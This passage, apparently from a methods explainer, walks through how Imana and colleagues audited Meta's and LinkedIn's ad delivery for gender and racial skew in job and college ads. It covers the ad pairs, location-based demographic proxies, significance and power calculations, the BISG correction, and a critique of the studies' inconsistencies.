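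In a second set of tests, Imana and colleagues kept the same public schools but replaced the three for-profit colleges with private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. They took the three largest from a 2018 list by Veterans Education Success, an advocacy group. Black students made up 26% of enrollment at DeVry University, 16% at Grand Canyon University and 19% at Keiser University. All three had more white students than Black students, and their shares of Black students were only 12 to 19 percentage points higher than the public schools'. DeVry's 44% admission rate would have failed the original filter. The predicted direction was the same, but the disparity used to predict it was much smaller.

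### Neutral wording and pictures

An equivalent pair can still produce misleading results if the ads differ. The near-invisible images in the 2019 study showed that Facebook's software analyzes an ad's pictures and changes the audience accordingly. A photograph of a woman in one ad and a man in the other could therefore create a skew unrelated to the employers, so auditors try to make the two ads identical except for the name of the institution.

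For the college ads, Imana and colleagues used the same headline, an invitation to enroll in an online degree program, and changed only the school's name. The picture was a logo or a view of the campus, with no faces. Each ad linked to the school's own page for online programs, so anyone interested could reach the real opportunity. The researchers also ran a separate set of ads with pictures of students from the schools' own advertising, to measure the added effect of those pictures.

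The job ads were less uniform. They showed a company's logo or a picture of its office, but on Facebook the text for drivers and sales associates was lightly edited from the employers' job descriptions, as in "Become a driver at Domino's and deliver pizza". Words from a job description might appeal more to one gender, so the researchers also ran the Facebook ads for software engineers with generic headlines, and got similar results. They don't report the same check for the other two occupations. All the LinkedIn ads had generic headlines, so the ads for drivers and sales associates differed somewhat between the two platforms, which makes the difference in results a little harder to interpret.

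Two ads in such a test can't be identical, because the model must be able to recognize the employer. The name, logo and link that identify the employer also carry information the auditor doesn't want. Both people and software can infer from a jeweler's logo that the job involves jewelry. An auditor could reduce this extra information by replacing the pictures with the employer's name in plain type, but couldn't remove it entirely.

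### What matching leaves uncontrolled

Imana and colleagues matched the jobs on qualifications and location but not on pay, hours or type of contract, and the driver jobs differ in all three. Morris (2024), in *Tip your Domino's driver next time you order a pizza*, gives a pay range of $3 to $15 an hour for the chain's drivers. Instacart's workers are independent contractors paid per order. NPR followed one of them, Hilary Gordon, through a ten-hour day in which she made $133 from eight orders, before small bonuses. On a bad day she had made $50 in six hours.

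The work is different too. Gordon bought the groceries as well as delivering them, while the app timed her. She also had to watch for orders with a dozen or more cases of water. Anyone who can deliver pizza can probably learn to do this, so the qualifications are similar enough, but the same people may not want both jobs.

Hours may matter most. Instacart's workers choose their own hours and on average work less than ten a week for the company. Restaurant Dive reported that 44% of nearly 300 ride-share drivers surveyed by the brokerage BTIG preferred the apps' flexible scheduling to more structured pizza delivery jobs. The women NPR interviewed often fitted the work around their children, and half of the shoppers in Instacart's 2022 survey were parents or cared for someone else.

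Suppose that women, on average, care more about flexible hours than men do. More women would then work for Instacart, and more women would click on its ads. A relevance model trained only on those clicks would show the Instacart ad to more women, as the auditor predicted, without having learned anything from the makeup of either workforce. This preference would cause both the de-facto skew and the delivery skew. Most other leftover differences might push the result either way, but this one produces exactly the pattern the auditor is looking for.

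Imana and colleagues would not accept this as an excuse for the platform. They recognize that a platform may use many factors to increase engagement, but argue that using factors unrelated to qualifications may be unlawful even when it helps the business. Their argument reasonably addresses whether job requirements explain the skew, but it doesn't show that the model learned from a past disparity, which is a separate claim. An auditor can run further ads to investigate particular differences between the jobs, such as hours.

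The colleges differ in tuition, which was not among the filters, and in what students get for their money. Imana and colleagues cite research in which students at for-profit colleges defaulted on loans more often and earned less than comparable students elsewhere. Their slides describe the pairs as "similar opportunities but one is of inferior quality". This fits badly with the claim that the two schools are equivalent, although in the paper they claim equivalence only in selectivity and the availability of online programs.

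They reply that academic ranking shouldn't matter because, without discrimination, each ad would reach a similar mix of racial groups however good the school is. This holds if quality attracts everyone equally, since a better school would then get more clicks from Black and white users alike, and the mix would stay roughly the same. The argument is weaker for tuition. If a high price puts off people with less money, and Black users in the audience have less money on average, the price alone could change who responds. The more expensive school's ad would then tend to reach relatively fewer Black users, so whether tuition exaggerates or hides the predicted skew depends on which school in the pair costs more.

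The researchers also acknowledge that prospective students may know one school's brand better, or have relatives who went there. They say they avoided elite schools and targeted a large random sample of people in states with no particular tie to the schools. This addresses alumni ties fairly well, since mainly elite colleges favor the children of graduates, and few people in a random sample of North Carolina voters will have a parent who attended Fort Hays State in Kansas.

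The pairing controls less well for familiarity. The filters kept only colleges with thousands of students and active advertising, which people are most likely to have heard of. But if for-profit colleges aimed their marketing at Black communities for years, Black users would probably know those names better than white users do. Whether this is a flaw in the test depends on what the auditor wants to show. Familiarity created by racially targeted marketing is one way a past disparity can affect ad delivery today, so it is arguably part of what the test is meant to detect. Imana and colleagues add that platforms give auditors no special access, which limits how many such factors outsiders can control for.

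Stricter matching would help only up to a point, because differences in pay, hours and price are often why two institutions attract different people. An auditor who insisted on identical terms would probably find few pairs with a large de facto skew. Using several pairs whose remaining differences vary from pair to pair is more practical. Flexible hours might explain a skew between Domino's and Instacart, but they are much less likely to explain one between software jobs at Netflix and Nvidia, and they are irrelevant to Strayer and Colorado State.

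## Running the two ads and calculating the difference

After predicting that the Instacart ad will reach relatively more women than the Domino's ad, the auditor has to find out who saw each one. Facebook's standard report to advertisers gives the gender of an ad's recipients but not their race. LinkedIn's report covers location, job title, industry and company, but not gender. To measure race on Facebook or gender on LinkedIn, an auditor needs another method.

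### Using places to stand for gender or race

LinkedIn and Meta both report where an ad's recipients are, and both let an advertiser upload a list of named people to target. In 2019 Ali and colleagues combined these features to infer race. Imana and colleagues adapted the method for job ads, using North Carolina's public voter records, which give each voter's name, zip code, county, gender, race and age. They split the state's counties in half and built a list of men from the first half and women from the second. If LinkedIn then reported that someone in a first-half county had seen the ad, they counted that person as a man.

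For the college ads, Imana and colleagues used media markets instead of counties, because Meta reports recipients by media market. One group of markets included Raleigh-Durham and Wilmington, and the other included Charlotte and Greensboro. They took Black voters from one group and white voters from the other, and discarded impressions outside both groups, such as those shown to traveling voters.

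This method creates a new problem, because gender or race now coincides with place. Suppose the Reeds Jewelers ad does better in the counties that supplied the women because Reeds has more stores there, and this adds 5 percentage points to the measured gap. If the real gender effect is 4 points, the auditor measures 9. To correct for this, the auditor repeats the test with the places swapped, taking women from the first half of the counties and men from the second. The difference in stores now subtracts 5 points, so the auditor measures −1. The average of the two runs is the real effect of 4 points.

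In both studies, Imana and colleagues reported each run separately instead of averaging them. A result is therefore more convincing when it appears with both the original and swapped audiences.

Imana and colleagues also tried the method with whole states, taking Black voters from Florida and white voters from North Carolina, then the reverse. In one test, an ad for a for-profit college reached an audience that was about 52% Black the first time and 70% Black after the swap. They suspect that people in the two states use Meta's platforms differently, though only Meta has the data to confirm it. The gap between this ad and its paired ad changed much less, from 12 points to 17, because most of the difference between the states affected both ads. Even so, the 5-point change is a reason to prefer places within one state.

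Some recipients will still be counted in the wrong group because people move or travel between the two sets of places. Errors can also come from matching. On LinkedIn, the researchers could match people only by first and last name, so a James Smith from a men's county could match a different James Smith who lives in a women's county. The auditor would then count that second man as a woman. On Facebook, the researchers added zip codes because the upload tool displayed a warning that names alone would produce too few matches.

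### Budgets, timing and fresh audiences

The two studies spent the same amount on each ad but used very different lists.

| | Job ads (2021) | College ads (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|
| People on each list | 790,768 to 954,714 | 30,000 |
| Budget per ad | $50 | $50 |
| Duration | One day, or until the money ran out | 24 hours |
| What the researchers counted | Impressions | People |
| Smallest count for an ad | About 340 | About 1,500 |

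Only about 12% of the names on the lists for job ads matched a LinkedIn account, so a list of 950,000 voters gave an audience of roughly 112,000 people. Facebook doesn't disclose its match rate.

A list doesn't need equal numbers of each group, because any imbalance affects both ads. One of the job-ad lists had 450,000 men and 500,000 women. For the college ads, Imana and colleagues used 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters per list for ethical reasons, so that their own targeting would not favor either group.

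The researchers took several precautions to keep other factors from affecting the comparison. They waited for Meta to approve both college ads before starting either, so that both ran over the same hours. For the job ads, they turned off the options that let a platform show an ad to people outside the uploaded list. On LinkedIn, the gender of those extra people would have been unknown, because a county identifies gender only for people on the list. They also ran the ads for the three occupations at different times so that the driver ads would not compete with the sales ads.

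Repeating the test generally requires new people. If an auditor shows the Domino's ad to the same list twice, the platform may already have learned from the first run who tends to click. The second run would then partly measure the effect of the first, making it weaker confirmation. Imana and colleagues therefore divided the voter records into separate lists, and swapping the counties doubled the number of lists they could use. In the college study, they drew each list at random and ran their trial ads on people who were not in the main tests.

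### The measure and its test

Let s1 be the group's share of recipients for the ad that the auditor predicts will reach relatively more of that group, and s2 its share for the other ad. The delivery skew is

**D = s1 − s2**

A positive D matches the prediction. For the driver ads, s1 is the share of women among the people shown the Instacart ad, and s2 is the share of women among those shown the Domino's ad.

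The auditor then has to judge whether D is larger than chance would easily produce. Both studies used the Z test for two proportions:

**Z = D / √[ s(1 − s)(1/n1 + 1/n2) ]**

Here n1 and n2 are how many people received each ad, and s is the group's share of all recipients combined. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. A Z of 2 means the measured gap is twice that size.

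The auditor must choose a threshold for Z before running the ads. In a two-sided test, a large gap in either direction counts as a finding, and the usual threshold is 1.96. If there is no real skew, Z falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 in about 5% of tests. In a one-sided test, only a gap in the predicted direction counts, so the whole 5% lies on one side and the threshold drops to 1.64. A one-sided test is more likely to detect a skew that matches the prediction, but the auditor cannot report an opposite skew as a finding.

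Imana and colleagues used a threshold of 1.96 in their study of job ads and 1.64 in their study of college ads, so a Z of 1.8 would count as a skew only in the college study. Either threshold is defensible. The lower one fits the method better because the auditor predicts the direction of the skew, but the higher one makes a positive result harder to dispute.

An auditor who runs many tests needs a further adjustment. With six independent tests and no real skew, the chance that at least one crosses a 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. In the college study, Imana and colleagues used Holm's correction, which ranks the tests by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no skew. The auditor compares the smallest of the six p-values with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on up to 0.05/1, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

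The correction for multiple tests nearly changed one of the five significant results for college ads with neutral images. The weakest had a Z of 2.07, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.019. This was the fifth smallest of the six p-values, so it had to be below 0.05/2, or 0.025, and it was. Under the simpler Bonferroni correction, which requires every p-value to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, the result would not have been significant.

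### One LinkedIn run in full

In one of the three runs of the driver ads on LinkedIn, Imana and colleagues could assign a gender to these impressions:

| | Men | Women | Total | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart | 194 | 232 | 426 | 54.5% |
| Domino's | 241 | 233 | 474 | 49.2% |
| Both | 435 | 465 | 900 | 51.7% |

The delivery skew is D = 54.5% − 49.2%, or 5.3 percentage points, in the predicted direction. The standard error is

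**√[ 0.517 × 0.483 × (1/426 + 1/474) ] = 0.0334**

or about 3.3 points. Z is therefore 5.3 / 3.34, or about 1.59, which falls short of both 1.96 and 1.64. If LinkedIn's system ignored gender, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would still turn up in about 5.6% of such tests.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1.2 to 11.8 points, so the result is compatible with no skew and also with a skew twice as large as the one measured. It is therefore not evidence that LinkedIn treated the two ads alike.

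### What a run of this size could detect

The power of a test is the probability that it will find a skew of a given size if the skew exists. Auditors usually aim for 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true gap must then be about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach the threshold, and another 0.84 are needed so that chance pushes the result below it only one time in five. With a standard error of 3.3 points, the smallest gap this LinkedIn run would reliably detect is about 9 points. A one-sided test would lower this only to about 8.

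If LinkedIn's true skew were the 5.3 points measured, a run of this size would produce a significant result only about 36% of the time. A few nonsignificant results from tests like this can rule out a very large skew but not a moderate one.

An auditor can detect smaller gaps by reaching more recipients. To detect a gap of 5 points with 80% power in a two-sided test, the auditor needs about 1,570 recipients of known gender for each ad. Fifty dollars bought 474 such impressions for the Domino's ad, so at the same price each ad would cost about $165. The auditor could also average D over several runs. Three runs of equal size would lower the reliably detectable gap from about 9 points to about 5.4, for no more than Imana and colleagues spent.

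With roughly 1,900 recipients per college ad, a one-sided test could reliably detect a gap of about 4 points. Halving the detectable gap requires four times as many people, so finding a 2-point skew would take about 7,700 recipients per ad. An auditor should do this calculation before buying any ads, because it shows how small a skew the test can detect and therefore how strong the evidence from a null result would be.

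### Hidden locations, repeat impressions and shared recipients

The table above leaves out a large part of both audiences because LinkedIn doesn't report counts for counties with two or fewer recipients. It showed the Domino's ad 806 times but gave a usable county for only 474 of those impressions. For the Instacart ad, the figures were 757 and 426. Across the six ads for which Imana and colleagues published this breakdown, the share of impressions without a usable county ranged from 31% to 44%.

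First, the unreported locations reduce the test's statistical power. If LinkedIn had reported every location and the shares of women had stayed at 54.5% and 49.2%, Z would have been about 2.10 instead of 1.59, and the same gap would have been statistically significant.

The hidden impressions could also have had a different gender mix. If women made up 55% of Domino's hidden impressions and 49% of Instacart's, the overall gap would shrink to about half a point. Imana and colleagues assume that men and women are spread evenly across North Carolina's counties, so they reason that the hidden cases don't distort their conclusions much. This is reasonable for large skews but less reassuring for a gap of 5 points, partly because the cutoff can magnify small differences. If three women in a county see one ad and two see the other, LinkedIn reports three for the first ad and none for the second.

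Another error is to count impressions instead of people, which makes a result look more certain than it is. The Z test assumes that every observation is independent, but a woman who sees the Instacart ad three times adds three female impressions. If everyone in the worked example had seen the ad exactly twice, the real sample would be half as large and Z would fall from 1.59 to about 1.12. The error matters less when the skew is very large. A Z of 11, like those for the sales ads on Facebook, would still be 5.5 if everyone had seen the ad four times. In the college study, Imana and colleagues avoided the problem by using Meta's "Reach" figure, which counts each person once.

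The same person can also see both ads. If all 30,000 people on a college list were reachable and Meta delivered the two ads independently, about 120 of each ad's 1,900 recipients would also see the other ad. Imana and colleagues note that this overlap breaks the test's assumption of independent samples, and they used large audiences to limit it. It is probably the least serious of these errors, because a Black user who sees both ads raises the Black share of both and adds little to the difference between them. If heavy users tend to see both ads, the test becomes slightly too conservative.

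### When the auditor has to infer race

Only a few US states list race in their public voter records. Elsewhere, an auditor can use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's name and location to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. The auditor labels someone as Black if their estimated probability of being Black exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, and then builds the lists as before, although some labels will be wrong.

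In a simple case, half the people on a list have the label "Black" and half have the label "white", and 20% of each half actually belong to the other group. Suppose the true Black share of recipients is 55% for one ad and 45% for the other, a gap of 10 points. The auditor correctly counts 80% of the Black recipients as Black, and wrongly counts 20% of the white recipients as Black:

- First ad: 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53%
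- Second ad: 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 55% = 47%

The measured gap is 6 points. If the error rate is e in both groups, the auditor measures 1 − 2e times the true gap. In their 2025 paper on inferred demographics, Imana and colleagues proved that even when the error rates differ, labeling errors shrink a real skew and don't create one where none exists. The proof assumes that the platform's skew depends on people's true race and not on whether BISG labels them correctly.

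BISG's error rate can be much higher than 20%. Imana and colleagues applied it to 100,000 North Carolina voters with a threshold of 50%. Of the people it labeled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to another group. Of those it labeled white, 14% were Black and 3% belonged to another group. At these rates, a list that an auditor believed to be half Black would be about a third Black.

Their correction estimates how many recipients of each ad have the wrong label. It assumes that an ad reaches a fraction R × S of the Black people on the list and R × (2 − S) of everyone else. R is the basic delivery rate, and an S below 1 means that the platform favors white users for that ad. The auditor doesn't know R or S, but the platform's report gives two numbers, the recipients labeled Black and the recipients labeled white. With BISG's error rates, these give two equations for the two unknowns. The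 auditor then calculates

**Corrected Black recipients = B × (1 − b) + W × w**

where B and W are the numbers of recipients labeled Black and white, b is the fraction of B who are not Black, and w is the fraction of W who are Black. A matching formula gives the corrected number of white recipients. The fractions b and w must describe the recipients, not the whole list. If the platform favors white users, the white people with a "Black" label see the ad more often than the Black people with the same label, so b is higher among the recipients.

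Imana and colleagues give an example with a list of 30,000 people, a delivery rate of 6.5% and an S of 0.87 for the first ad. The second ad has no skew. The first ad reaches 976 people labeled Black, of whom 43.3% are actually Black, and 1,065 labeled white, of whom 11.4% are actually Black. The corrected number of Black recipients is 976 × 0.433 + 1,065 × 0.114, or about 544.

| | Black share, first ad | Black share, second ad | Gap | Z |
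|---|---|---|---|---|
| True race known | 43.5% | 50.0% | 6.5 points | 4.07 |
| Inferred race, uncorrected | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2.2 points | 1.39 |
| Inferred race, corrected | 27.6% | 33.1% | 5.5 points | 3.73 |

The uncorrected test does not detect the skew, but the corrected test recovers most of it. The corrected gap is still smaller than 6.5 points because only a third of the list is actually Black, and the same preference for white users produces a smaller difference in shares on such a list.

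The researchers then simulated many values of S, list sizes and BISG thresholds. With a list of 10,000 people, or about 650 recipients per ad, the uncorrected test missed skews with an S between 0.73 and 0.91. For a list that was truly half Black, these skews correspond to gaps of about 4.5 to 13.5 points. With 30,000 people, it missed gaps of about 2.5 to 7.5 points. Raising the BISG threshold from 50% to 90% narrowed this range to between 2.5 and 4 points. The corrected test detected the skews that the uncorrected one missed.

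The correction is useful for estimating the size of a skew, but its higher Z scores are doubtful. In the simple case, the auditor can divide the measured 6 points by 0.6 to recover the true 10. But this enlarges chance variation in the gap by the same factor, so Z, the ratio of the gap to its standard error, shouldn't change. Imana and colleagues put the corrected counts into the ordinary Z formula as if they had observed them directly, which leaves out the extra variation. Under the conditions of their example, but with no skew in either ad, the corrected test would give a false positive roughly a quarter of the time instead of 5%. They acknowledge that they model only the expected error and leave its variance to future work, but this problem would remain even if an auditor knew BISG's error rates exactly.

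An auditor can therefore use the uncorrected counts to test whether a skew exists, since labeling errors don't produce false findings on average, and use the correction to estimate how large it is. To gain statistical power, the auditor needs more recipients or better labels. Raising the BISG threshold to 70% improves the labels, reducing the fraction of people labeled Black who are actually white from 47% to 38%. But it also excludes everyone whose name and address don't clearly indicate a race, so the auditor has to start with a larger pool of names and learns less about how the platform treats the people left out.

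## What the tests found for job ads and college ads

In February 2021, Imana and colleagues ran each of their three pairs of job ads three times on Facebook, using a different list of North Carolina voters each time. All nine runs produced a significant delivery skew in the predicted direction. Women made up a larger share of the audience for the Instacart ad than for the Domino's ad, for Netflix than for Nvidia, and for Reeds Jewelers than for Leith Automotive. On LinkedIn, only one of nine runs produced a significant skew.

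| Runs with a significant skew | Facebook, "conversion" goal | Facebook, "reach" goal | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drivers | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineers | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associates | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

All nine Facebook results were significant, which rules out chance as the cause of the skew. They are weaker evidence that the skew follows the gender makeup of the employers' workforces, because they cover only three pairs of employers. Suppose Facebook always sent one ad in each pair to relatively more women, for reasons unrelated to who works there. Repeated tests of a pair would then give the same result, and all three pairs would match the prediction by luck one time in eight.

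The driver ads are the most convincing pair for comparing jobs with similar qualifications. Piotr Sapiezynski, who worked with Korolova on the 2019 study but not on this one, was interviewed for MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs*. He called the differences between delivering pizza and delivering groceries negligible, but said that selling cars and selling jewelry might require different qualifications. The sales ads had Z scores of 11 or more in every Facebook run, so some very strong statistical evidence comes from the pair whose qualifications match least well.

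The software jobs were in the San Francisco area, so few of the North Carolina voters who saw these ads could have taken the jobs. The test itself therefore probably deprived few women of an opportunity.

The magazine also reported that the Domino's ad reached more men than women and the Instacart ad more women than men. The test doesn't depend on this, because it measures only the difference between the two audiences.

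Facebook spokesperson Joe Osborn told MIT Technology Review that the system considers many signals to show people the ads that will interest them most, and he did not dispute the measurements. His explanation is compatible with the results, since a system that predicts interest can show men and women different ads for reasons unrelated to their qualifications.

### When the advertiser asks only for reach

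For their main tests, Imana and colleagues chose Facebook's "conversion" goal, which they expected most employers to use. With this goal, Facebook looks for people likely to take an action such as submitting an application. This also gives Facebook a possible defense. If men are more likely to apply to Domino's, Facebook could say it sent the ad to more men because the advertiser wanted applicants.

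The researchers therefore ran the three pairs again with "reach", the goal for showing an ad to as many of the targeted people as possible. The skew was significant in seven of the nine runs. In all three occupations, the gap between the two ads was smaller than under the conversion goal.

Imana and colleagues hold the platform responsible for the skew that remains under the reach goal, because an advertiser who chooses that goal has not asked the platform to find people likely to respond. This seems right, though the cause of the remaining skew is unclear. In Meta's formula, the estimated action rate should matter much less when the advertiser wants only views. The skew might instead come from the ad quality score or from the bids that Facebook sets for the advertiser.

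The gap under the reach goal and the extra gap under the conversion goal don't separate Facebook's share of the responsibility from the employer's. Facebook built the model that predicts conversions, and the employer can't see its predictions. The auction can also turn a small difference in predictions into a large difference in delivery. Imana and colleagues suggest that if goals based on engagement skew job ads, the platform may have to prevent the skew or stop offering those goals to employers.

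The evidence that the reach goal reduces the skew is also weaker than the evidence that a skew remains. The researchers ran the two sets of ads at different times, so other differences between the runs could explain some of the change. A direct test would split one list at random and run ads with both goals at the same time. An employer who switches to the reach goal will probably get a more even audience, but may pay to reach more people who have no interest in the job.

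### How much LinkedIn's results can show

The LinkedIn ads also used the "Job Applicants" goal, which LinkedIn described as showing ads to the people most likely to view or click on them. So the lack of a clear skew is not simply a result of asking LinkedIn for the widest possible audience.

For one of the three voter lists, Imana and colleagues published the number of men and women who received each ad. The shares and Z scores below are calculated from those counts. A positive gap matches the prediction.

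| Predicted to reach more women / fewer women | Share of women, first ad | Share of women, second ad | Gap | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart / Domino's | 54.5% | 49.2% | +5.3 points | 1.59 |
| Netflix / Nvidia | 53.1% | 52.7% | +0.5 points | 0.15 |
| Reeds / Leith | 46.4% | 52.5% | −6.1 points | −1.56 |

The average gap is −0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 4. On this list, LinkedIn's delivery probably did not skew toward the makeup of the workforces by more than about 4 points on average. The individual results are less informative because a run of this size would reliably detect only gaps of at least about 9 points for the driver and software ads and about 11 points for the sales ads. LinkedIn could have skewed any one pair moderately without the test detecting it.

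Errors in identifying gender could also have hidden part of a real skew on LinkedIn. If 10% of each gender were counted in the wrong group, the measured gap would be 80% of the true one. The Facebook results don't have this problem because Facebook reported gender directly.

The LinkedIn tests could still have detected a very large skew. If each Facebook sales ad had 3,000 impressions, a Z of 11 would mean a gap of about 14 percentage points, which a single LinkedIn run of the sales ads would detect about 95% of the time. So the two platforms probably did treat the sales ads differently. The reason is unknown. LinkedIn had worked on fairness in some of its recommendation systems, but Imana and colleagues knew of no public claim that it had done so for ads.

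### The one significant LinkedIn result

The direction of LinkedIn's only significant result is uncertain because the researchers contradict themselves. They write that the skew in this run of the sales ads was "in the opposite direction from expected", but then describe it as more women for the Reeds ad, which is what they had predicted.

The counts in the table above suggest that the mistake is in the description of the Reeds ad. They come from a different run of the same pair, in which relatively more women received the Leith ad. This is only indirect evidence, because the direction could have changed between runs. The paper's delivery data, which Imana, Korolova and Heidemann describe in *Research Outputs from Auditing for Discrimination in Job Ad Delivery*, should show where the mistake is.

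Taken alone, the result is weak evidence either way. Its Z score was 2.15, just above the significance threshold of 1.96. If LinkedIn ignored gender, at least one of nine independent runs would still cross that threshold about 37% of the time. The result would not be statistically significant after correcting for nine tests.

The three LinkedIn runs of the sales ads may be more informative together. Imana and colleagues report Z scores from 1.54 to 2.15. If all three skews had the same direction, the combined Z would be at least 3, which would be hard to attribute to chance. LinkedIn would then have sent the two ads to different mixes of men and women, probably with a skew opposite to the gender difference between the workforces. If the directions differed, the three results would largely cancel out. The published data could also resolve whether the directions matched. Repeated impressions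 would weaken the combined result. If everyone had seen the ad exactly twice, a Z of 3 would fall to about 2.1.

If delivery of the Leith ad skewed toward women, that would count against the idea that LinkedIn reproduces the disparity between jewelers and car dealers, but it would not show that LinkedIn's delivery is unrelated to gender. An auditor who counts only skews that match the known disparity could miss a skew like this.

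### College ads with neutral pictures

The college study tested race instead of gender, and only on Meta. Imana and colleagues ran the ads between April 2023 and April 2024. Meta had already begun to adjust the delivery of housing ads by then, but not education ads. The researchers ran one set of tests with media markets and another with whole states.

The table gives the delivery skew in percentage points for the original and swapped audiences. A positive number means Black users made up a larger share of the for-profit college's audience than of the public college's.

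| Pair | Neutral ads, media markets | Neutral ads, states | Colleges' own ads, media markets | Colleges' own ads, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer / Colorado State | 6, 7 | 5, 5 | 10, 11 | 8, 12 |
| American InterContinental / Fort Hays State | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 12, 13 | 12, 17 |
| Monroe / Arizona State | 4, 5 | 3, 5 | 9, 12 | 7, 9 |

All 24 differences matched the prediction, and 21 were significant before correction for multiple tests. With neutral ads, five of the six tests that used media markets and four of the six that used states were significant. The weakest of those four had a Z of 2.13, very close to the threshold after Holm's correction, so it is less secure than the others.

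The three nonsignificant results all came from one pair, American InterContinental and Fort Hays State. The four tests of this pair with neutral ads had Z scores of 2.07, 1.32, 0.99 and 0.59, all in the same direction. Together they give a Z of about 2.5, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Imana and colleagues conclude that the skew with neutral ads was significant only for the other two pairs, but Meta probably skewed this one as well, by about 2 points, which is too small for one test to detect reliably.

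The tests found real but modest skews. In those that used media markets, Strayer's neutral ad reached on average about 65 more Black people per 1,000 recipients than Colorado State's did. Among Black and white students, the Black share of enrollment is 76 percentage points higher at Strayer. Imana and colleagues write that Meta's algorithms "would recreate historical racial skew" even if a school targeted its ads evenly. The results support this as to direction, since delivery of the neutral ads skewed the same way as enrollment, but the skew in delivery was less than a tenth as large.

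A small skew could still affect many people if it persisted across a large campaign. If each school's ad reached a million people, a difference of 65 per 1,000 would put 65,000 more Black people in Strayer's audience than in Colorado State's. The tests don't show whether the skew would persist at that scale, because each lasted one day and cost $50 per ad.

### The colleges' own ads

The skews were larger when Imana and colleagues used ads that the colleges had run themselves. They recorded the apparent race of the people pictured in each school's ads in Meta's public Ad Library. The for-profit colleges more often showed Black people, and the public colleges more often showed white people. The researchers then chose one representative ad from each school, picking ads that showed a Black person for the for-profit college and a white person for the public one.

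In the tests that used media markets, these ads produced skews of 9 to 13 points, compared with 2 to 7 points for the neutral ads. All six were significant, with Z scores from 5.53 to 7.43. The tests that used states gave skews of 7 to 17 points.

These results better reflect ordinary advertising, since colleges do use pictures of students. They are weaker evidence about a past disparity, because the two ads in a pair now differ in their pictures as well as their schools. For American InterContinental, the average skew in the media market tests rose from about 2.5 points with neutral ads to about 12.5 points with the colleges' own ads, so most of the larger skew apparently came from the content of the ads.

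Software that analyzes pictures, as in the 2019 experiment with near-invisible images, could explain much of the increase. But users could see the students' faces in the college ads and may have responded differently to them, so the college tests can't separate the effect of the software's analysis from the effect of what Meta learned from clicks. The ads also contained the schools' own text.

Imana and colleagues describe the larger skews as Meta amplifying the cues in the colleges' ads. Their design can't show whether a picture of a Black student has a stronger effect in an ad for Strayer than in one for Colorado State. An auditor could test this by running two ads for each school that differ only in whether the student pictured is Black or white. If the picture changed both schools' audiences by the same amount, the effects of school and picture would add. If it changed Strayer's audience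 more, Meta's system would be responding to the combination of school and picture.

The colleges share responsibility for these larger skews because they chose the pictures. A college that wants a more even audience can change its pictures without Meta's help, but the neutral ads suggest that some skew would remain.

### Three schools with past legal scrutiny

Imana and colleagues also ran the second set of pairs, with DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser in place of the original for-profit colleges. They again used the schools' own ads. They wanted to know whether Meta would skew such schools' ads even if the schools had changed their marketing.

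In all six tests, Black users made up a larger share of the private school's audience than of the other school's. The skew between DeVry's ad and Colorado State's was 8 points with both the original and swapped audiences. In one of these tests, Black users made up 52% of DeVry's audience and 44% of Colorado State's. Another pair had a significant skew of 5 points in both tests. The third pair's skews of 1 and 2 points were not significant.

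The researchers label the other two pairs inconsistently. The nonsignificant results belong to Grand Canyon and Fort Hays State according to their list of schools, but to Keiser and Arizona State according to their graph captions. This matters because Keiser became a nonprofit in 2011, while Imana and colleagues classify Grand Canyon as for-profit. If the captions are correct, both for-profit schools had a significant skew and Keiser did not. If the list is correct, Keiser had a significant skew and Grand Canyon did not, which would be evidence against the idea that Meta's system responds mainly to for-profit status.

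These tests are weaker evidence than the neutral ads that ad delivery reproduced disparities in enrollment. Those disparities were much smaller here, and the pictures could have caused some or all of the skew. The researchers did not run neutral ads for these three pairs, so the school's effect is unknown. Still, Meta delivered ads for at least two of these schools to relatively more Black users, although the researchers had targeted equal numbers of Black and white voters.

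### Whether larger disparities produced larger skews

If Meta's system learns from past disparities, pairs with larger disparities might have larger delivery skews. Imana and colleagues suggest this may explain the weak result for American InterContinental and Fort Hays State. The table compares the difference in Black enrollment with the average skew across the tests that used media markets and states, both in percentage points.

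| Pair | Enrollment gap, all students | Enrollment gap, Black and white students only | Average skew, neutral ads | Average skew, colleges' own ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer / Colorado State | 72 | 76 | 5.8 | 10.3 |
| Monroe / Arizona State | 35 | 83 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| American InterContinental / Fort Hays State | 27 | 49 | 2.0 | 13.5 |

With neutral ads, the skews rank in the same order as the enrollment gaps among all students. When only Black and white students are counted, Monroe and Arizona State have the largest gap but not the largest skew. The difference between 5.8 and 4.3 could also be due to chance. The clearest pattern is that the pair with the smallest gap had the smallest skew, which would happen by chance one time in three. With the colleges' own ads, that pair had the largest skew.

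Other differences between the schools could also explain the order. For example, a school that advertises heavily on Meta gives the platform more data about who responds to its ads. The job study doesn't help much because a large Z score can come from a large skew or a large number of impressions, so a high Z for the sales ads doesn't show that they were more skewed than the driver ads.

To test the relationship properly, an auditor would need many more pairs. If the correlation between the enrollment gap and the delivery skew were 0.5, detecting it with 80% power would take about 29 pairs. Testing each pair on both the original and swapped audiences would cost $5,800 at $50 per ad. Finding enough pairs would be harder than funding the ads, because only three for-profit colleges passed the original filters. An auditor would have to relax those filters and accept less similar schools, or include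 other kinds of institutions with good demographic records.

A weak correlation would not rule out that Meta's system reproduces disparities. Delivery also depends on competing ads, so two schools could have the same difference in Meta's predictions but different delivery skews. A strong correlation across many pairs would be much better evidence than a few more pairs whose directions match, because an unrelated feature of one or two schools would be less likely to explain it.

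### Replications

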